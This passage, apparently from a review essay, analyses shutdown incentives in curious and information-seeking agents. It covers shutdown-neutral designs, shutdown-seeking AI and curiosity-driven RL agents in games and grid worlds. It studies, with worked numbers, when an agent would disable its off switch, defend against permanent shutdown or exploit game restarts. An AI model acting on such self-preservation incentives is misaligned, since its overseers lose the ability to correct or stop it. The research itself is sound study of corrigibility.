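4. Resisting shutdown is costly. For every way of resisting, the agent has a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every length and better at one of them.
5. The agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, so whenever the fourth condition holds, it does not resist.

Suppose an attempt to disable the switch in the off-switch example fails 1 time in 50. The information seeker with 10 steps and 8 unknown bits then has the following prospects.

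| Choice | Bits if shut down before step 3 | Bits if it runs for 10 steps | Chance of an early shutdown | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 2 | 8 | 50% | 5 |
| Disable it | 1 | 8 | 1% | 7.93 |

An ordinary information seeker compares the total information it expects from each choice and disables the switch. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length of life. It leaves the switch alone because doing so yields 1 bit more in a short life and the same amount in a long one. A reward agent that earned 1 unit per step would make the same choice, because it would get 2 units in a short life or 10 in a long one by leaving the switch alone, and 1 or 9 by disabling it.

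Thornley expects an agent to lose something by resisting shutdown in almost every situation, because resistance takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goal. This is less certain for an information seeker. Suppose it has nothing to read at step 2 because an experiment is still running. It can use that step to disable the switch without losing any information, whether it ends up running for a short or a long time. The fourth condition then fails, and the agent may disable the switch at random. Thornley suggests that people could increase what the agent loses by resisting, and a small penalty for tampering would be enough here.

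The argument can also fail when surviving teaches the agent something. Thornley discusses an agent that takes its survival after resisting as evidence of its own power. An information seeker would value such evidence for its own sake. Suppose it thinks its method of disabling the switch has a 1/2 probability of working. If it tries the method and survives, that probability rises to 2/3, a gain of 0.08 bits. Disabling the switch is then worth 8.08 bits in a long life and 1 bit in a short one, while leaving it alone is worth 8 and 2. Neither choice is better at both lengths, so neutrality does not determine which one the agent makes.

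Thornley also develops a stronger condition that settles such cases. The agent maximises expected utility as if the probability of each length were fixed, at values the designers can choose. If they fix the chance of a short life at 10%, leaving the switch alone is worth 7.4 bits and disabling it about 7.37, so the agent leaves it alone. If they fix the chance at 5%, leaving it alone is worth 7.7 bits and disabling it about 7.73, so the agent disables it just to learn whether its method works. Thornley expects such evidence to matter less as agents learn more about their abilities.

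Thornley accepts that his agents can be reckless about shutdown. In one example, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing will almost certainly get it shut down before it can earn another $100, but it steals anyway, because stealing pays more however long it lives. He replies that people could then shut it down and retrain it. The agent would still take care not to be hit by a car, because only a shutdown signal counts as the end of its life. It might also "manage the news" by arranging to be shut down if things go badly, although Thornley expects the resources needed to arrange this in advance to discourage it.

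Thorstad's main objection is that the design has a high "safety tax", meaning that the agent gives up too much performance for safety. He discusses experiments in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins on a grid, where they could press a button to delay their shutdown. The training encouraged the agents to vary the length of their lives at random. They learned to do this almost perfectly, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length. But an ordinary agent would often collect more coins by choosing the longer life, and Thorstad points out that there is no limit to how much an agent could lose by choosing at random. If an information seeker could learn 1 bit in a short life and 1,000 in a long one, choosing each half of the time would give it an average of 500.5 bits, compared with 1,000 if it always chose the long life.

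The drawback of indifference takes a different form if the agent is never sure how long it will live. It then no longer chooses its lifespan at random, but it won't give up even 1 bit of information in a short life to make a long one more likely. This refusal is a serious problem if the operators want the agent to keep running, but it is also why the agent doesn't resist shutdown.

### Agents that want only to be shut down

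Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking AI has a strong preference about how long it runs, because shutdown is its only final goal. It learns only when learning brings shutdown closer. If operators offered to shut it down once it had read all 8 bits, it would read them in order to be shut down, and so would only appear to be a knowledge seeker.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that this goal is easier to train than utility indifference, which requires precisely balancing the normal goal against the shutdown goal. For an information seeker, that balance depends on how much it still expects to learn, which a real agent could only estimate. They acknowledge that utility indifference avoids giving the agent an incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button.

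A shutdown-seeking AI is also less likely to keep checking whether it has reached its goal. While it is running, it can be sure it hasn't succeeded, and once it has shut down, it can't check anything. The information seeker with the 90% test has no such stopping point unless its designers add a penalty for continuing.

A shutdown-seeking AI may shut down before it has been useful, so Goldstein and Robinson suggest using such AIs to test a development process and then building AIs with other goals for practical work. The later AIs would have no incentive to seek shutdown, but they would also lack the safeguard of shutting down when they acquired a dangerous ability.

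The AI must also want its shutdown to be permanent. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences against being permanently disabled while it was off, especially if it had another goal to pursue afterwards. If that other goal were to gain information, the AI would have the same reason to protect itself as an ordinary information seeker.

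## Curious game-playing agents and the end of the game

Most of the agents discussed so far exist only as mathematical models, but researchers have trained many programs to explore out of some form of curiosity, usually in video games. Games end often, so these programs give some evidence of how curiosity affects the way an agent treats its own end. In most of these games, however, the agent can start again after it dies, and several results depend on whether its training takes the restart into account.

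### Avoiding death because the restart is boring

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games and Super Mario Bros. The agent's reward is the error in its prediction of what it will see next:

$$r_t=\lVert f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the current screen and *a<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's action. The function φ reduces a screen to a short list of features, and *f* is a neural network that predicts the features of the next screen. The network's predictions improve in places the agent has often visited, so the reward there falls.

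A learning agent normally receives a signal when an episode ends, so that it expects no further reward. Burda and colleagues removed this signal because an agent can learn from it how to do well at the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, an agent can get a high score if its only reward is 1 for every step it is alive and 0 when it dies. With the signal in place, a curious agent might play well only because it had learned to stay alive.

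Without the signal, the agent's estimate of its future reward includes what it will see after the game restarts. Death is then an event like any other, "to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents did learn to avoid it, which Burda and colleagues explain by noting that dying sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the ball destroys them, but when the agent runs out of lives, the familiar wall returns.

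This explanation is plausible, but Burda and colleagues did not test it, which they could have done by restarting the agents in unfamiliar places. If it is right, the agents avoided death because of how the games were built. An agent stuck in a dull part of a game with an interesting opening would then have a reason to die, because dying would return it to the opening.

The clearest evidence that curiosity can prolong a game came from two-player Pong with curious agents controlling both paddles. Their rallies grew so long that the program running the game began to cycle through background colours and stopped responding to their actions.

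### Staying alive without any curiosity

Prediction error is never negative, so if the end of an episode is worth zero, a curious agent has a reason to stay alive whatever it is curious about. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, the earlier paper on imitation learning, shows how strong this effect can be. In one of its experiments, the second program that would normally reward the learner for resembling an expert had learned nothing and gave every action the same positive reward.

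The learner controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing the expert, and did better than a program trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A constant reward contains no information about how to hop, but an agent can collect more of it by staying upright.

The same bias is harmful if the task is to finish quickly. In a small example, an expert moves from a start state to a middle state and then to a goal. The learner gets a reward of about 0.3 for the first move, about 0.48 for the last and almost nothing for moving back. If each step reduces the weight of later rewards by 1%, the expert's route earns a total of 0.77. Going back to the start once before finishing earns 1.06, so the learner prefers to delay the end.

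A reward that can be negative may have the opposite effect. One common formula gives mostly negative rewards early in training, because the second program can then easily tell the learner from the expert. Learners often respond by ending their episodes early to avoid further penalties. This agrees with the theorems of Martin and colleagues, although those concern agents that already know their environment.

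### Game over as a pause or as the end

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) directly compares the two ways of treating the end of a game. Its agents received a different curiosity reward, based on two neural networks. The first has fixed random connections and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second is trained to predict those numbers on the screens the agent has visited. The agent's reward is the second network's prediction error, which is high on unfamiliar screens.

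The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with deadly obstacles and rewards that can be hundreds of steps apart. The agent's expected curiosity reward stopped at game over in one version and continued into the next game in the other. With no reward from the game itself, the second version found more rooms, including 21 of the 24 on the first level in one run.

Burda and colleagues explain why with the example of Alice, a player who wants to try a difficult manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If the game ended, she would only lose time replaying familiar parts of it. But if she treats game over as the end of everything interesting, she may become too cautious to try.

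For example, suppose the secret room is worth 50 units of novelty, staying put is worth 20, starting again is worth 15, and the manoeuvre fails 70% of the time. If game over is worth nothing, trying the manoeuvre is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15, so she stays put. If she counts the restart, trying is worth 15 + 0.7 × 15 = 25.5, so she takes the risk.

How much an agent loses from a restart depends on how far it has to travel to find something new. In the example in the next table, new territory gives 1 unit of novelty per step, familiar territory gives none, and each step reduces the weight of later rewards by 1%. Carrying on without interruption is then worth 100 units.

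| Familiar steps after a restart | Loss if the agent counts the restart | Loss if it treats game over as final |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 100 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 100 |

An agent that can return quickly to new territory has little reason to avoid game over. If getting back takes a long time, its reason to avoid game over is almost as strong as if it were permanent. The version of the agent that treats game over as final is therefore the closer model of permanent shutdown, even though its game also restarts. The experiment measured the rooms the agents explored and their scores, not how often they died, so it supports the argument about caution only indirectly.

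The difference was smaller when the agents also received rewards from the game. Burda and colleagues suggest that these rewards helped to preserve useful behaviour. They let only the curiosity reward continue past game over, because an agent that expected to keep earning game rewards could exploit restarts. It could collect a reward near the start, deliberately end the game and repeat the cycle forever. A reward seeker could therefore have a lasting reason to end each game, whereas a curious agent would have at most a temporary one, because the repeated events would soon stop being new.

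Dying can also be interesting in itself. During one early game, the curiosity reward rose sharply several times when the agent lost a life, and also when it narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. This resembles the information seeker that learns from a death percept, but losing a life in this game doesn't end the episode.

Agents trained on both kinds of reward often became reckless once they had collected all the game rewards they could reliably get. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous situations stayed novel because they were hard to reach, so the agents rarely experienced them. An information seeker may also take great risks late in life, but for a different reason: it has little left to lose.

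### Living longer for the sake of variety

A curious agent loses interest in what it can predict, but an agent that values variety itself can enjoy a familiar world forever. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, designed such an agent. At each step it receives

$$\alpha\,H(A\mid s)+\beta\,H(S'\mid s,a)$$

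where the first term measures the unpredictability of its own actions in state *s*, and the second measures the unpredictability of the state that follows. The weights α and β determine how much each counts. In most of the experiments β was 0, so the agent valued only variety in its own actions.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues represent death as a state where the only available action leaves the agent in place. Neither its actions nor its future states can vary there, so the state is worth zero and the agent avoids it. They describe this as an implicit "survival instinct". *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains the same principle by reversing the usual view that curiosity serves reward. Rewarding states matter because they help the agent keep living and exploring.

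The best policy is random, with more probability on actions that lead to more varied futures. Suppose eight of an agent's nine actions return it to the same state and the ninth kills it. Let γ be the weight of the next step relative to the present one, and set α to 1 and β to 0. The formula of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then gives the agent's value as

$$V=\ln\left(1+8e^{\gamma V}\right)$$

and the probability of the fatal action as *e*<sup>−*V*</sup>. If γ is 0.5, that probability is about 1.5% per step. If γ is 0.99, the agent has so much variety to lose that the probability is practically zero. It is never exactly zero, because even a fatal action adds a little variety.

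In a simulated game of cat and mouse, the mouse had to reach food before it starved and could hide in a safe area. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared their variety-seeking agent with a survival agent, which received a reward of 1 for every step it was alive. They made the survival agent act randomly often enough that both agents lived equally long on average. The survival agent circled an obstacle in the same direction about 90% of the time, while the variety seeker used both directions almost equally. The variety seeker also lured the cat away from the food and then went to eat.

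The two agents differed in the same way when they balanced a pole on a moving cart. The survival agent kept the pole nearly upright, far from the angle that would end the episode, while the variety seeker swung it from side to side. Both agents have a reason to stay alive, but staying alive is enough to fulfill only the survival agent's goal. These results resemble Ring and Orseau's claim that a knowledge seeker is not just a survival agent.

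Valuing unpredictable surroundings can shorten an agent's life. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the controls unreliable in one half of the cart's track, agents with a higher β spent more time there, and some died much sooner as a result. In a different test, agents that looked far enough ahead spent less time in a room where their movements were random, because they couldn't reliably reach food from it.

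Unlike an information seeker, the variety seeker does not need to learn anything. With nine harmless actions always available, it gets ln 9, or about 2.2 units, at every step, even if it knows the environment perfectly. An information seeker is indifferent to shutdown once it has read all 8 of its unknown bits, but the variety seeker never becomes indifferent.

### When an error is not a lack of knowledge

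Agents that seek prediction error can also have a reason to stay on after they have nothing left to learn. Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair and predicts each toss as 0.5, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. Its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, but its information gain is zero because no result changes its beliefs about the coin.

Burda and colleagues tested this weakness in their study of curiosity-driven learning by putting a television in a virtual maze. The agent could change the channel, which showed a random picture each time. The television greatly slowed the agent's progress towards a goal at the far end, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal. Agents driven by the same kind of prediction error also got stuck in Montezuma's Revenge, where they moved back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so they could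 never predict exactly when they would cross from one room to the other.

Burda and colleagues distinguish four causes of prediction error: too little experience, randomness in what the agent predicts, a model that cannot represent the right answer, and flaws in how it learns. The error is a good guide for exploration only when it comes from too little experience. Random network distillation avoids the second and third causes because the agent predicts the output of a fixed network similar to its own. Its reward therefore tends to fade with experience, as an information seeker's does, but the reward measures how unfamiliar a screen is rather than how much the agent's beliefs about the world change.

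*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same warning about some newer exploration rewards. If these rewards do not separate random noise from what the agent has yet to learn, they may not shrink as the agent gets to know its environment. Operators therefore could not assume that such an agent would have less reason to stay on as it learned.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

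Recent experiments suggest that an agent may need extra help to avoid death or cope with a restart. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, point out that death gives an agent no direct feedback. To discourage the agent from exploring states that end the episode, they added an internal reward modelled on the early development of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. In a simulated walk along a pavement, where the agent got little reward and no explanation when the episode ended, it learned to avoid such states in a way that resembled fear conditioning in animals.

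The designers gave this agent a drive to stay alive, so the result does not show that curiosity produces one. By contrast, the agents in Burda and colleagues' curiosity study learned to avoid death without being rewarded for it, because dying returned them to a part of the game they could already predict.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used a computer search to find a useful combination of four general drives. The resulting reward helped agents on the tasks used in the search and on one new task. But when the agents had a reset action that was absent from the search, learning collapsed, and they did worse than agents trained only on the task. The paper concludes that such a search adapts a drive to the environments it is given, "including what they leave out". A drive that works well in training may therefore fail when the agent first gains control over a reset.

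None of these experiments tested whether an information-seeking agent would resist being shut down. The Atari agents could stay alive only by playing better, and they had no way to stop an operator from ending the game. They also learned from a huge number of games. The main experiments with random network distillation ran 128 copies of the environment in parallel and produced almost 2 billion frames. The network could learn from deaths because its training continued after them, but an agent cannot learn from its own permanent shutdown.

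### Knowledge seekers in a grid world

The experiments closest to the theory used AIXIjs, the software demonstration of universal agents. Unlike the game-playing agents, its knowledge seekers keep explicit probabilities over possible worlds. Each world is a grid in which one or more tiles contain a dispenser that gives rewards at random.

*AIXIjs* includes a trap tile that gives an agent a constant penalty and that the agent can never leave. However, it compares the knowledge seekers on a fixed 10 × 10 grid with a single dispenser, and mentions no trap there. The published account in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* lists only empty tiles, walls and dispensers, and its environment has no episodes that could end. The comparisons therefore did not test how the knowledge seekers respond to a fatal state.

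The experiments did show what an information seeker does when it has nothing left to learn. In one version, the agent knew the layout of the grid but not where the dispenser was. Once it found the dispenser, every action had an information value of zero, and the agent wandered aimlessly because the software breaks ties at random. After 200 steps it had visited about 77% of the reachable tiles on average. In another version, the agent was uncertain about each tile separately, so it still had tiles to learn about after finding the dispenser, and it visited about 99%.

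The entropy-seeking agent and the square agent stayed at the dispenser once they had found it, because its random rewards were the only remaining source of surprise. If the first version had contained a trap in a known place, these agents would have had a reason to avoid it, since a trap always returns the same percept. The information seeker would have been indifferent, and its random walk could have taken it into the trap because of how it broke ties, even though it had no preference for ending its exploration.

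Traps do appear in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), which used the same software to test reward agents that explore thoroughly. Each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. Two of the agents, Inq and BayesExp, explore to gain information. The third used Thompson sampling, picking one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. All three explored until they fell into a trap. A fourth, Mentee, avoided the traps by leaving exploration to a mentor that knew where they were.

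A pure information seeker would not necessarily have been so reckless. If it could learn whether a tile was a trap only by stepping on it, stepping on a tile with a 20% chance of being a trap would give it an expected 0.72 bits. By the earlier condition for accepting a risk, it would do so only if it had less than 0.72 ÷ 0.2 = 3.6 bits left to learn elsewhere. But if it had to cross such tiles to learn anything more, it would learn nothing by staying still, so it would take the risk.
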